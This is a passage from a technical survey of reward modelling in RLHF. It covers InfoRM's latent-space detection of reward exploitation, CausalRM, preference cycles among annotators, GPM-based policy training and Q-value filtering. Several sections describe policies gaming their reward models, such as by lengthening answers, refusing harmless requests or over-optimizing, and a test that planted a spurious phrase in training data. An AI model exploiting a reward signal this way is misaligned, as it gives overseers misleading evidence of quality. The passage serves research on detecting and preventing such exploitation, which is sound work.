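The baselines were reasonably strong, because Miao and colleagues tried several learning rates and KL weights for them and reported comparisons with the best settings. InfoRM still won more often than it lost in every comparison, though it barely beat WARM on AlpacaFarm.

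The reward models differed much less than the policies. On the helpfulness data, the ordinary model was 73.6 percent accurate and InfoRM 73.7 percent. On the harmlessness data, the figures were 72.3 and 72.7 percent. On unfamiliar data, InfoRM scored one point higher on AlpacaEval and six points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where both models were below 50 percent. No one would have expected such different policies from such small differences on familiar data.

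It is less certain that removing irrelevant information explains the better policies. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote shorter answers on a dozen datasets, which fits that explanation, but Miao and colleagues didn't test whether the latent vector still encoded length, for example by training a probe to recover it. The penalty also pulls latent vectors towards zero, which discourages extreme scores, and this might explain the better policies instead. Hong and colleagues' sum-to-zero penalty also discourages extreme scores, and it too produced shorter answers and a better policy.

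Later accuracy results give another reason to doubt that InfoRM works mainly by filtering out style. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared InfoRM with the ordinary loss on four base models. InfoRM improved accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points on RewardBench but only 0.7 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers substance to style. Filtering out style should have produced a larger gain on RM-Bench.

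### Exploitation as distance in the latent space

The 2025 paper extends the method from reward-model training to policy training. GPT-4 flagged a trained policy's responses as exploiting the reward model if they were excessively cautious, missed the point of the request, or were long and repetitive. For all four base models, across 15 datasets, the flagged responses were far from the starting policy's responses in InfoRM's latent space, while the unflagged ones were close.

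Miao and colleagues measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much the starting policy's responses normally vary in each direction. If m and C are the mean and covariance of their latent vectors, the distance of a new response with latent vector s is

D(s) = √[(s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m)]

Suppose the starting responses have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another, with no correlation. Measured in standard deviations, a response 2 units from the mean has a distance of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. In a comparison on one model and dataset, this measure separated the flagged responses more clearly than Euclidean or cosine distance did.

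During reinforcement learning, the distance becomes a penalty, called IBL, with a weight γ. The policy maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − γ D(s)

An ordinary KL penalty grows whenever the policy changes the probabilities of its words, even if it only rephrases a good answer. IBL lets the policy rephrase, as long as the answer's latent vector stays close to those of the starting policy's answers. Miao and colleagues relate IBL to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which lowers the estimated reward where little data supports it. However, IBL also lowers the reward for a good answer if it is unlike anything the starting policy would write.

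The next table compares both versions of the method with an ordinary reward model plus a KL penalty. GPT-4 again judged the policies' answers.

| Base model | InfoRM, helpfulness, win / loss (%) | InfoRM, harmlessness, win / loss (%) | InfoRM with IBL, helpfulness, win / loss (%) | InfoRM with IBL, harmlessness, win / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
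| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 71.2 / 6.9 | 42.1 / 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 76.1 / 8.8 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 64.8 / 11.3 | 33.9 / 27.1 |

InfoRM alone did not reliably replace a constraint on the policy. On harmlessness prompts, it lost to the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty for two of the four base models, and its policies got worse late in training, as judged by GPT-4. Adding IBL turned both losses into wins. IBL made little difference where exploitation was rare. For example, when the researchers halved the ratio of harmlessness to helpfulness prompts, InfoRM with IBL beat plain InfoRM on helpfulness by only 26.3 to 24.0 percent.

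### Computing the detection metric

The same distance gives a measure of how much a policy is exploiting its reward model, the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP). The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect responses from the starting policy and the current policy, and compute InfoRM's latent vector for each.
2. Compute the squared distance D² of each of the current policy's responses from the starting policy's distribution.
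3. Convert D² into a p-value, the probability that a response from the starting policy would be at least as far away. If the starting latent vectors are normally distributed in d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom.
4. Report the share of responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01.

With 128 dimensions, the average D² is 128 and the 0.01 threshold is about 168. An unchanged policy should have a MOP of about 1 percent. In the experiments, when a policy was trained against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as the outliers appeared.

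In practice the baseline may be higher than 1 percent. Miao and colleagues drop the most distant starting responses before fitting the distribution, so that it looks closer to normal. This shrinks the estimated spread, which increases the distances. They also map the latent vectors in a way that preserves local structure. Anyone using the metric should first compute it on fresh responses from the starting policy to measure the baseline.

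The 2024 paper used a cruder index. It clustered the policy's responses, measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response of the starting policy, and summed these distances, weighted by cluster size. It also proposed stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average earlier change. MOP could also be used to decide when to stop, and both measures can guide the choice of β when no true reward is available.

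Neither measure works with every reward model. In 2024, Miao and colleagues plotted the hidden states of an ordinary reward model and found them more scattered, with outliers that GPT-4 had not flagged as exploitation. The 2025 paper repeats the claim that the pattern is specific to InfoRM's compressed space. A developer who wants to use either measure therefore has to train an InfoRM model, even if the policy trains against a different reward model. The 2024 evidence for the difference comes from two-dimensional projections, which preserve neighbourhoods better than distances, so it doesn't show how many more false alarms an ordinary reward model would give.

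A low MOP is also weak evidence that a policy trained with IBL is good, because IBL penalizes the distance that MOP measures. GPT-4's flags are a more independent check, and they became rarer with IBL, but they cover conspicuous failures, such as refusing a harmless request. A fluent, plausible answer containing a false claim might fall in the middle of the latent distribution, where MOP would not count it as an outlier.

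### CausalRM's two factors

InfoRM discards whatever its latent vector leaves out. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from GRM's) adds a second latent vector for that information. Its reward model, CausalRM, splits the hidden state into a causal factor of 128 numbers, meant to hold whatever determines preference, and a non-causal factor of 512 numbers, meant to hold the rest. Both are noisy latent vectors like InfoRM's. A linear reward head takes only the causal factor as input, and after training it uses the factor's mean, without noise.

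Confining the head to one factor doesn't control what each factor contains, so training adds four terms to the ranking loss:

- A KL penalty on the causal factor, with a weight of 0.001, acts as InfoRM's bottleneck.
- A KL penalty on the non-causal factor, also weighted 0.001, stops that factor from growing without limit.
- A reconstruction loss, weighted 0.001, trains a linear layer to rebuild the hidden state from both factors together. Without it, the factors could lose information that neither the ranking loss nor the penalties protect.
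- An adversarial loss, weighted 0.05, removes information about the reward from the non-causal factor.

The adversarial loss uses a second head, which learns to rank the two responses from the non-causal factor alone. A gradient reversal layer sits between the factor and this head. It leaves values unchanged in the forward pass but multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass. The head therefore learns to rank better while the rest of the network learns to make that ranking harder. If the network succeeds completely, the head can only guess, and its ranking loss stays at 0.69.

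The adversarial loss removes anything that predicts the label from the non-causal factor, while the reconstruction loss encourages the model to keep that information somewhere. If longer responses tend to win in the training data, the two losses together push information about length into the causal factor, where the reward head can use it. Only the KL penalty on that factor counteracts this, and it limits information about correctness just as much.

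### CausalRM's results in mathematics and dialogue

For mathematics, Yang and colleagues trained reward models and PPO policies from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the preference pairs that Nath and colleagues built. They also trained InfoRM and Nath and colleagues' contrastive reward model for comparison. The table gives averages over three runs, with GSM8K and MATH as the familiar tests and five other benchmarks as the unfamiliar ones. The policy was trained from a model that solved 66.9 percent of the familiar problems and 80.0 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

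| Reward model | Reward accuracy, familiar (%) | Reward accuracy, unfamiliar (%) | Problems solved by policy, familiar (%) | Problems solved by policy, unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 83.0 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| Contrastive | 68.3 | 82.2 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 74.0 | 89.6 |

CausalRM had the best averages on all four measures, although the ordinary reward model was more accurate on MATH (60.2 versus 58.4 percent). The contrastive model had already produced most of the policy's improvement over ordinary PPO. Much of the gain on unfamiliar problems came from GSM-Hard, where the policy scored 50.3 percent with the ordinary reward model, below its starting point, and 70.1 percent with the contrastive one. This later test of Nath and colleagues' losses, by other researchers on a newer base model, supports them.

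Reward accuracy poorly predicted how well these policies performed. The ordinary, contrastive and InfoRM reward models had accuracies within a point of one another on unfamiliar problems, but their policies solved between 50 and 89 percent of those problems.

InfoRM's collapse shows how a bottleneck can fail. As training went on, its policy often stopped before giving a final answer in the required format, so many of its solutions couldn't be marked correct. Yang and colleagues also took correct solutions and made only the final answer wrong. InfoRM lowered its score in 29.1 percent of cases, compared with 65.0 percent for the ordinary reward model. Its score evidently depended very little on the final answer, which determines whether a solution is correct.

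The penalty weight may be the cause. Yang and colleagues used β = 0.1, which the InfoRM papers recommend based on dialogue experiments, and don't mention tuning it for mathematics. They set the corresponding weight in CausalRM a hundred times smaller, and CausalRM's accuracy fell when they raised it to 0.01.

This also makes it harder to tell whether two factors are better than one. In an ablation, removing the non-causal factor reduced accuracy by 4.0 points on familiar problems and 3.1 on unfamiliar ones. The ablated model's scores match the InfoRM baseline's on every benchmark, so the two seem to be the same reward model. If that model's penalty weight was 0.1, the comparison changed the strength of the penalty as well as the number of factors.

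In dialogue, where InfoRM did not collapse, the large language model Qwen3-Max judged the policies' answers. On unfamiliar prompts, the CausalRM policy won 51.3 percent of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 16.1 percent. It won 31.6 percent and lost 17.8 percent against the contrastive policy, and won 38.7 percent and lost 19.5 percent against InfoRM's. Two other judge models also preferred CausalRM to each alternative. CausalRM's margin was smaller over InfoRM than over the ordinary reward model, which suggests that the bottleneck did help in the setting it was designed for.

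### Tests on length and a stock phrase

To test for length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped correct mathematical solutions by length and averaged the scores in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.13 without the adversarial loss, and 0.14 with a single factor. The other reward models mostly gave longer solutions lower scores, so length bias doesn't always favour long responses.

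Yang and colleagues also compared CausalRM with two methods that require specifying which feature to ignore. ODIN uses a separate reward head for length. The other method penalizes dependence on a named feature using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far two distributions differ. The standard deviations were 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for the MMD method, so CausalRM depended less on length without being given a feature to suppress.

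In another test, the researchers planted a false cue in the dialogue data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the preferred training responses and 20 percent of the dispreferred ones. They call the resulting bias sycophantic, although the phrase is a stock opening that doesn't express agreement with the user's beliefs. At test time, they added it to both kinds of response with a probability of 30 percent.

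| Reward model | Accuracy, original data (%) | Accuracy, planted phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6 | 59.2 |
| Contrastive | 71.1 | 62.2 |
| InfoRM | 70.8 | 66.8 |
| CausalRM | 72.3 | 70.6 |

Choosing the response with the phrase, and guessing when both or neither had it, would be right on 80 percent of the training pairs, which is better than any of these reward models did on the original data. If the researchers added the phrase to each test response independently, exactly one response has it in 42 percent of test pairs. An ordinary reward model that always followed the phrase in those pairs would then score about 62 percent. The ordinary model actually scored 59.2 percent, which suggests that it relied on the phrase almost completely.

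CausalRM lost only 1.7 points, which is impressive but hard to explain, because nothing in its objective marks such a good predictor as irrelevant. Yang and colleagues say that separate factors make it easier to keep spurious variation away from the reward head, but that doesn't explain how training identifies the phrase as spurious. Their ablations make the result harder to explain. Removing the KL penalty on the causal factor lowered the score by only half a point in this test, while removing the penalty on the non-causal factor, which the reward head doesn't use, lowered it by 6.7 points.

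### Whether the factors are causal

A feature causes a preference if changing that feature alone would change people's choices. Preference pairs show only which features accompany the choices people made. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering causes from such data is still an open problem in general, but they defend their use of the word "causal" with a theorem and an experiment.

The theorem gives conditions under which the learned factor holds exactly the same information as the true causes of the reward. The data must come from several environments that differ only in spurious features. For example, one group of annotators might see mostly long responses and another mostly short ones. The environments must differ enough to expose any dependence on those features, and the learned factor must have the same distribution in all of them. This rules out a factor that depends on length,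 because its distribution would differ between the two groups. The learned factor must also be sufficient to predict the reward, and the true causes must contain nothing superfluous. These last two conditions prevent the learned factor from merging cases that the true causes distinguish.

CausalRM's training doesn't establish these conditions. It uses no environment labels, and none of its losses compares the causal factor across environments. The adversarial loss only tests whether the non-causal factor predicts preference. The theorem gives conditions that would justify the name "causal", but we don't know whether this reward model meets them.

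The experiment is more persuasive because it intervenes on a cause directly. Yang and colleagues edited only the final answers of mathematical solutions. CausalRM's score fell in 86.1 percent of cases when they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and rose in 86.6 percent when they did the reverse. The contrastive reward model came next, at about 70 percent in each direction. Both kinds of edit leave the working inconsistent with the answer, so a reward model that only penalized inconsistency would have failed half of the test.

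This shows that CausalRM responds to one known cause of correctness in mathematics. In dialogue, no single feature determines which response is better, and Yang and colleagues report no comparable experiment there. "Predictive" and "non-predictive" would be more accurate names than "causal" and "non-causal" for what the losses separate.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the developer must know or have | What it adds to training | How it can fail |
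|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | A penalty weight that suits the task | A short latent vector and a KL penalty | Drops decisive information if the weight is too high; keeps incidental features that predict the labels |
| InfoRM with IBL | An InfoRM model, responses from the starting policy and a value for γ | A distance calculation for every response during policy training | Penalizes good answers unlike the starting policy's; misses exploitation that looks normal in the latent space |
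| CausalRM | Weights for four added losses | A second latent vector, an adversarial head and a reconstruction layer | May treat a strongly predictive incidental feature as causal |
| ODIN and the MMD method | Which features to suppress, and how to measure them | A separate head or an added penalty | Leaves features that nobody listed |

The extra computation for training is rarely a problem. CausalRM took 6.5 hours to train on eight GPUs, compared with 6.2 for an ordinary reward model. Tuning takes more computation because some failures become obvious only during PPO, as InfoRM's did in mathematics after barely showing in its reward accuracy. Editing the decisive part of a response and checking whether the score changes takes much less computation, and would have given a warning of InfoRM's failure.

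InfoRM and CausalRM use the preference labels to determine what information reaches the reward head, while reward models built on sparse autoencoders let a person inspect individual features and choose which to suppress. Relying on the labels is risky when annotators disagree, because a feature that does little to predict the majority's choices may be the one a minority cares about most.

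## Disagreement among annotators and the limits of a richer representation

The ranking loss assumes that one score per response can explain everyone's choices. When annotators disagree in certain ways, no set of scores can match their pooled choices, however much information the hidden state holds. A representation that distinguishes more responses may then fit the preferences no better than one that represents some responses identically.

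### A cycle among three responses

A single score per response can represent some disagreement among annotators. Suppose they prefer response A to B 60 percent of the time, B to C 60 percent of the time, and A to C 69.2 percent of the time. The ranking loss is lowest when each score gap equals the log-odds of the preference, log [p/(1 − p)], where p is the share of annotators who choose the first response. Here the log-odds are 0.405, 0.405 and 0.81, so scores of 0.81 for A, 0.405 for B and 0 for C match all three comparisons.

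Now suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank the responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Every annotator is consistent, but two groups out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century theorist of voting. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same cycle, in which each response beats the next with probability 2/3. The log-odds of 2/3 are log 2, so the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. For any scalar reward r, the score gaps around the cycle are

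(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

so no choice of scores can fit all three comparisons.

Some cycles are almost certain to exist in a large enough set of responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, under assumptions about how annotators' rankings arise, that any three responses have at least a fixed chance of forming a cycle. A larger set contains more separate trios, so the chance that none of them forms a cycle shrinks exponentially. Cycles may still be rare, and the damage they do to a reward model depends on how many trios form them and how lopsided the preferences are. Labels from language models can also contain cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that cycles in a model's repeated choices may come from a mixture of several consistent orderings.

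### Two sources of loss

Dong and colleagues measure how well a reward model fits by its excess loss, which is its ranking loss minus that of an ideal predictor that knows the pooled preference p for every pair. If the representation, which they call an embedding, gives two responses the same vector, the head must give them the same score.

Let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart, and let q = σ(r − r′) be the probability that the reward model assigns to the first response. Then

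excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ q)

where KL(p ‖ q) = p log (p/q) + (1 − p) log [(1 − p)/(1 − q)]. The KL(p ‖ p̃) part is the embedding loss, which comes from merging responses that annotators treat differently. The KL(p̃ ‖ q) part is the agreement cost, which comes from preferences that the scores fail to reproduce even after merging. The equation is exact because q is the same for all the pairs that the embedding confuses, so only their average preference affects how well q fits.

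In Dong and colleagues' example, the three responses have the binary features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). A coarse embedding keeps only the first feature and merges A with C. A beats B with probability 2/3 and C beats B with probability 1/3, so the average over these two pairs is 1/2. The average for the merged pair, A and C, is also 1/2. Equal scores reproduce these averages perfectly, which leaves no agreement cost. The embedding loss on each pair of distinct responses is

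KL(2/3 ‖ 1/2) = 2/3 log (4/3) + 1/3 log (2/3) = 0.057 nats

(a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms).

A fine embedding keeps both features and separates all three responses, so its embedding loss is zero. Each response wins one comparison and loses the other by the same margin, so the best-fitting scores are again equal. The reward model therefore predicts a probability of 1/2 when the true probability is 2/3, and the agreement cost is also 0.057 nats.

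| Embedding | Embedding loss per distinct pair | Agreement cost per distinct pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse (A and C merged) | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Fine (all separate) | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The extra feature only moved the loss from one term to the other. A developer who saw the agreement term rise might blame the richer representation, even though the reward model's predictions had not changed.

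### Whether a finer embedding can fit worse

Dong and colleagues go further and argue that a richer embedding can increase the total. They compare embeddings of increasing dimension and assume that these are nested, meaning that every smaller embedding also merges any responses that a larger one merges. Adding coordinates to an existing embedding satisfies this assumption, but embeddings from two networks trained separately, or with different objectives, generally don't, so the result doesn't directly apply to comparing a contrastive reward model with an ordinary one.

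With nested embeddings, the mean squared difference between p and p̃, which they call e, can only fall or stay the same as dimensions increase. They also prove a lower bound on the excess loss with two parts. One is 2e, and the other grows with the frequency of cycles that remain visible after merging, giving less weight to cycles that contain very one-sided preferences. For the fine embedding in the example, the bound is about 0.012 nats, while the actual excess loss is 0.038. (Both figures are averages over random draws, a third of which pair a response with itself.)

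They prove only that a lower limit on the frequency of visible cycles rises as e falls, not that the cycles become steadily more frequent as the embedding grows. The limit is also weak. It is at most 1/4 − 48e, so it can be above zero only when the embedding predicts the pooled preferences to within about seven percentage points.

If the larger embedding contains the smaller one, a head on the larger embedding can ignore the added dimensions and reproduce any reward that was possible with the smaller one. The total excess loss therefore cannot increase with the best possible head.

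The lower bound is compatible with this because it covers only rewards whose score gap for each pair is no larger in size than the log-odds of p̃. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but it can exclude the best reward. Suppose annotators choose A over C 90 percent of the time but split evenly between A and B and between B and C. This could happen if half of them love B and the other half dislike it. An even split has log-odds of zero, so A and C must each have the same score as B, and therefore the same score as each other.

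| Embedding and reward | Excess loss per distinct pair |
|---|---|
| A and B merged, best reward | 0.068 |
| All separate, best reward under the condition | 0.123 |
| All separate, best reward without the condition | 0.049 |

Separating A from B makes the fit worse under the condition, but ordinary reward-model training doesn't impose that condition, and without it the separation improves the fit. The decomposition holds for every reward and supports the weaker conclusion that a richer representation may not improve the fit, because cycles set a minimum loss that no representation can reduce. Compression can still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as limiting exploitation by a policy, but the excess loss doesn't measure those.

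### Jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues tested the decomposition on synthetic preferences and three real datasets: people's ratings of jokes from Jester, converted into pairwise preferences; people's rankings of types of sushi from Sushi; and human judgements from MT-Bench. They represented the items in the real datasets with small pretrained sentence encoders, grouped the items by their embeddings, and fitted one score to each group.

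On all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the dimension increased. Dong and colleagues say the total of the two is often lowest at an intermediate dimension, though for MT-Bench they say only that this may be the case. They show the best dimensions only as low points on plotted curves.

Subdividing groups cannot make the best possible fit worse, so an intermediate minimum needs another explanation. The gradient descent that fitted the scores may not have converged with many groups, or the groups may not have been nested. In the DPO version, Dong and colleagues kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group. They did not refit the rewards as the groups became finer, so the total could rise. The experiments show loss moving between the two terms, but they are poor evidence for choosing a smaller hidden state.

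They also considered whether training the embedding and the reward together would find the best balance. Each round of the procedure they analyse fits both to the current responses, then shifts the distribution of responses towards high scores by multiplying each probability by e^(βr) and rescaling. They prove that this shift can raise or lower both the embedding error and the frequency of cycles. The error rises, for instance, if the pairs that the embedding describes worst also have high scores. In a synthetic run of ten rounds, the total excess loss increased.

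They also prove that the procedure can converge only where every remaining response has the same score, and they call this point degenerate. But a policy that produces only several equally good answers would also fit that description. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can also converge while scores still differ. The analysis doesn't apply to ordinary reward-model training, which uses fixed preference pairs.

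None of this predicts how good a policy will be. The excess loss is an average over a fixed distribution of responses, and a policy soon moves away from that distribution during training. Dong and colleagues trained no policies on the real datasets, so they did not test whether the embedding with the lowest excess loss would produce the best policy.

### Replacing the score with a comparison

Another option is to stop using a single score, since no single score can represent a cycle. A language model can take both responses as input and predict which one people prefer, but comparing K responses this way takes on the order of K² passes through the model, and the prediction can depend on which response comes first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from SMORM's, avoids both problems with its General Preference Model (GPM). GPM processes each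 response once, as an ordinary reward model does, but its head turns the final hidden state into a short vector instead of a score.

The vector has 2k numbers, arranged in k pairs, and a total length of 1. If (a, b) is one of these pairs for response i and (a′, b′) is the corresponding pair for response j, that pair contributes

λ (b a′ − a b′)

to the log-odds that people prefer i to j. The weight λ depends only on the prompt, so different pairs can matter for different requests. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign, which guarantees that the two win probabilities add up to one. Training minimizes the ranking loss with this quantity, divided by a constant, in place of the score gap.

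With a single pair (k = 1), each response is a point on a circle at some angle θ, and the log-odds are λ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ). If A is at 240 degrees, B at 120 and C at 0, then A is 120 degrees ahead of B, B is 120 ahead of C, and C, going round the circle, is 120 ahead of A. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so with λ = 0.8 the log-odds that each response beats the next are 0.69, which is a probability of 2/3. The model therefore fits the cycle with no excess loss. If all the responses lie on a small arc, the sine is nearly proportional to the difference in angle, and the angle works like an ordinary score. Zhang and colleagues prove that enough pairs can represent any pattern of preferences among a finite set of responses.

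The researchers tested this on cycles built from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They compared A with B on one criterion and B with C on another, and kept the trios that formed a cycle. GPM predicted 100 percent of the preferences on all four datasets, while an ordinary reward model predicted between 50.0 and 62.9 percent. A scalar score can rank at most two of the three pairs in a cycle correctly. Because the researchers created the cycles by switching criteria, and each dataset had only 216 to 363 examples, the test shows that GPM can represent cycles but doesn't measure how often real annotators produce them.

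GPM also did better on RewardBench after training on about 80,000 Skywork pairs. With Gemma 2B, average accuracy was 74.9 percent for the ordinary reward model, 80.3 percent for GPM with two numbers per response, and 82.3 percent with six. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best GPM reached 91.9 percent, compared with 90.6 for the ordinary model. Cycles can hardly explain these gains, since RewardBench only measures how often a model picks the better of two responses. The Gemma baseline may also have been weak, since Xie and colleagues' equivalent model averaged 78.6 percent. A probe would be needed to test whether GPM's hidden states improved, because accuracy doesn't measure that.

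Giving up the single score can increase estimation error. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyzes a case in which a scalar reward explains the preferences among K responses. An estimator that assumes such a reward can combine all K − 1 comparisons involving a response, while one that treats every pair separately cannot. The upper bound on the second estimator's error is larger by a factor of order √K, which leaves more room for a policy to exploit mistakes. GPM lies between these extremes because it uses the same vector for a response in every comparison.

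### Training a policy on comparisons

When preferences form a cycle, every response loses to another, so a policy trained on comparisons needs a different goal. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when no response beats all the others, it is unclear what an optimal policy is. Zhang and colleagues aim for a mixture of responses that no other policy beats on average. In the three-response cycle, this means giving each response a third of the time.

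Their training method, General Preference Optimization (GPO), works in rounds. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and GPM computes each one's average log-odds against the whole set. GPO then trains the policy so that the log of each response's probability changes in proportion to this average. Suppose the policy writes A 60 percent of the time and B and C 20 percent each. C beats A and loses to B, so its average is 0.6 × 0.69 − 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.28. The average is 0 for A and −0.28 for B, so C becomes more probable and B less so. The policy still learns from one number per response, but that number changes as the policy's responses change.

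Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with GPO and with SPPO, an earlier method that uses win probabilities. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Method and reward-model size | Win rate, ordinary → GPM (%) | Length-controlled win rate, ordinary → GPM (%) | Average length, ordinary → GPM (tokens) |
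|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 42.1 → 45.6 | 40.0 → 36.1 | 2,136 → 2,498 |
| GPO, 2B | 44.2 → 48.3 | 42.2 → 37.7 | 2,151 → 2,582 |
| SPPO, 8B | 40.9 → 41.6 | 42.6 → 39.5 | 1,948 → 2,385 |
| GPO, 8B | 38.6 → 41.5 | 40.4 → 39.0 | 1,969 → 3,249 |

In all four comparisons, GPM raised the plain win rate and lowered the length-controlled one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may reward comprehensive answers, which tend to be longer. But in the last row, where the answers became longest, the GPM policy scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, below both the ordinary reward model's policy (8.26) and the starting model (8.03), which looks more like over-optimization. A version of GPO that corrects for length produced almost identical length-controlled win rates with the two kinds of reward model, 45.6 and 45.5 percent.

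How the policy uses GPM's output seems to matter a great deal. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) kept GPM's pairs of numbers separate for longer. For each pair, their method compares a response with seven others to the same prompt, rescales the results to a standard deviation of 1, and only then adds the pairs together using the weights λ. This prevents a pair with a large spread, perhaps one that tracks length, from dominating the rest. If one pair's share of the variation grows during training, a controller reduces that pair's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

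Starting from the same Llama model, this method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5 percent with answers averaging 1,600 tokens. GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size, trained on the same preference data, reached 41.9 percent. Rescaling all the pairs together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about four points and lengthened the answers to 2,104 tokens. Switching off the controller lowered the win rate by 3.7 points.

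With only one pair of numbers per response, the win rate was 44.2 percent. A single pair can represent a cycle, so the ability to represent cycles explains little of the improvement. Most of the improvement came from using several pairs and balancing them during policy training. Umer and colleagues obtained their main results with one base policy and one preference dataset. Three pairs worked best, but they caution that this number may not be the best for other datasets.

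## Using the representations to steer, filter and assign credit

Umer and colleagues got most of their improvement by training the policy on several numbers per response instead of one. Developers can go further and use the whole hidden state, which the reward model already computes for every response. Researchers have used it to discard bad solutions, choose between possible continuations, edit the reward, and adjust how much credit each response gets in reinforcement learning. Ordinary reward models have hidden states too, so success in one of these uses doesn't show that a special training objective was necessary. To show that, researchers would need to use an ordinary reward model's hidden states in the same way and compare the results, which most of the experiments didn't do.

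### Filtering solutions by Q-value

The contrastive loss trains the hidden states of good solutions to point in similar directions, so a single goal state can represent all of them. Nath and colleagues computed this goal state by running every preferred solution in the training set through the reward model and averaging the hidden states at the final tokens. The Q-value of a token in a new solution is the cosine similarity between the token's hidden state and the goal state. They discarded any solution containing a token with a negative Q-value, then took a majority vote among the rest. The table shows the results for 50 solutions to each problem, all from the CodeLlama base model.

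| Measure | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, majority vote of all 50 | 84.8 | 55.6 |
| Accuracy, majority vote after filtering | 86.0 | 59.6 |
| Correct solutions, before → after filtering | 74.9 → 84.0 | 40.2 → 52.0 |
| Solutions discarded | 35.9 | 65.6 |
| Tokens saved | 25.5 | 55.6 |

The rule is strict, since a single low value rejects a solution. On MATH, about 20 of the 50 solutions were correct on average, but the filter kept only about 17, correct or not, so it must have discarded some correct ones. The rule is also biased towards short solutions, because a long solution has more tokens at which a noisy Q-value can fall below zero.

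The saving in tokens is hypothetical, because Nath and colleagues took solutions that had already been generated and counted the tokens after the first negative Q-value. To save those tokens in practice, a developer would have to run the reward model alongside the generator. Both models have 7 billion parameters, so scoring a token takes about as much arithmetic as generating it. Generating and scoring 44.4 percent of the tokens on MATH would therefore take about 89 percent of the arithmetic needed to generate all 50 solutions. On GSM8K the figure would be about 149 percent, so filtering would increase the total arithmetic. Filtering would do better on elapsed time, because a model can score many tokens at once but has to generate them one by one.

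Nath and colleagues did not test the same filter with a threshold on an ordinary reward score. Their closest control is a majority vote among a reward model's top-scored solutions. A vote among the contrastive model's top five was slightly more accurate than the Q-value filter on both benchmarks, so the Q-values added nothing to that model's score. This is expected, since the two are closely correlated. The ordinary reward model did best with its top 25 solutions, which gave 85.8 percent on GSM8K and 56.5 percent on MATH. The contrastive objective thus made little difference to filtering on GSM8K but improved accuracy on MATH by about three points, which a developer could have obtained from the score alone.

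One could test whether Q-values require contrastive training by building a goal state from an ordinary reward model's hidden states and applying the same filter. The threshold would need tuning on separate problems, because the ranking loss doesn't push the boundary between good and bad solutions toward a cosine of zero.

The examples in the goal state also affect how well the filter works. Nath and colleagues varied their number from 1 to 30,000. With more preferred examples, the filter discarded more solutions, but about the same proportion of those it kept were correct. Mixing in dispreferred examples made the filter worse. Averaging the hidden states at random tokens instead of final ones left accuracy almost unchanged on GSM8K (85.9 percent) but lowered it to 57.3 percent on MATH.

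Q-values might also locate the mistake in a solution. In one example, the solution multiplies the price of a dozen donuts by the number of donuts in a dozen, and the Q-value drops there. But Nath and colleagues also show examples in which the Q-values miss the error, and they do not report how often each happens. A proper test would take solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step and compare how often each reward model's Q-value, or its score for the unfinished solution, first drops at that step.

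### Steering towards a prototype

A goal state can also guide a language model while it generates text. In guided decoding, the model generates several continuations of a response. A search procedure ranks them by multiplying the probability the model gives each one by a confidence score from another source, then keeps the highest-ranked.

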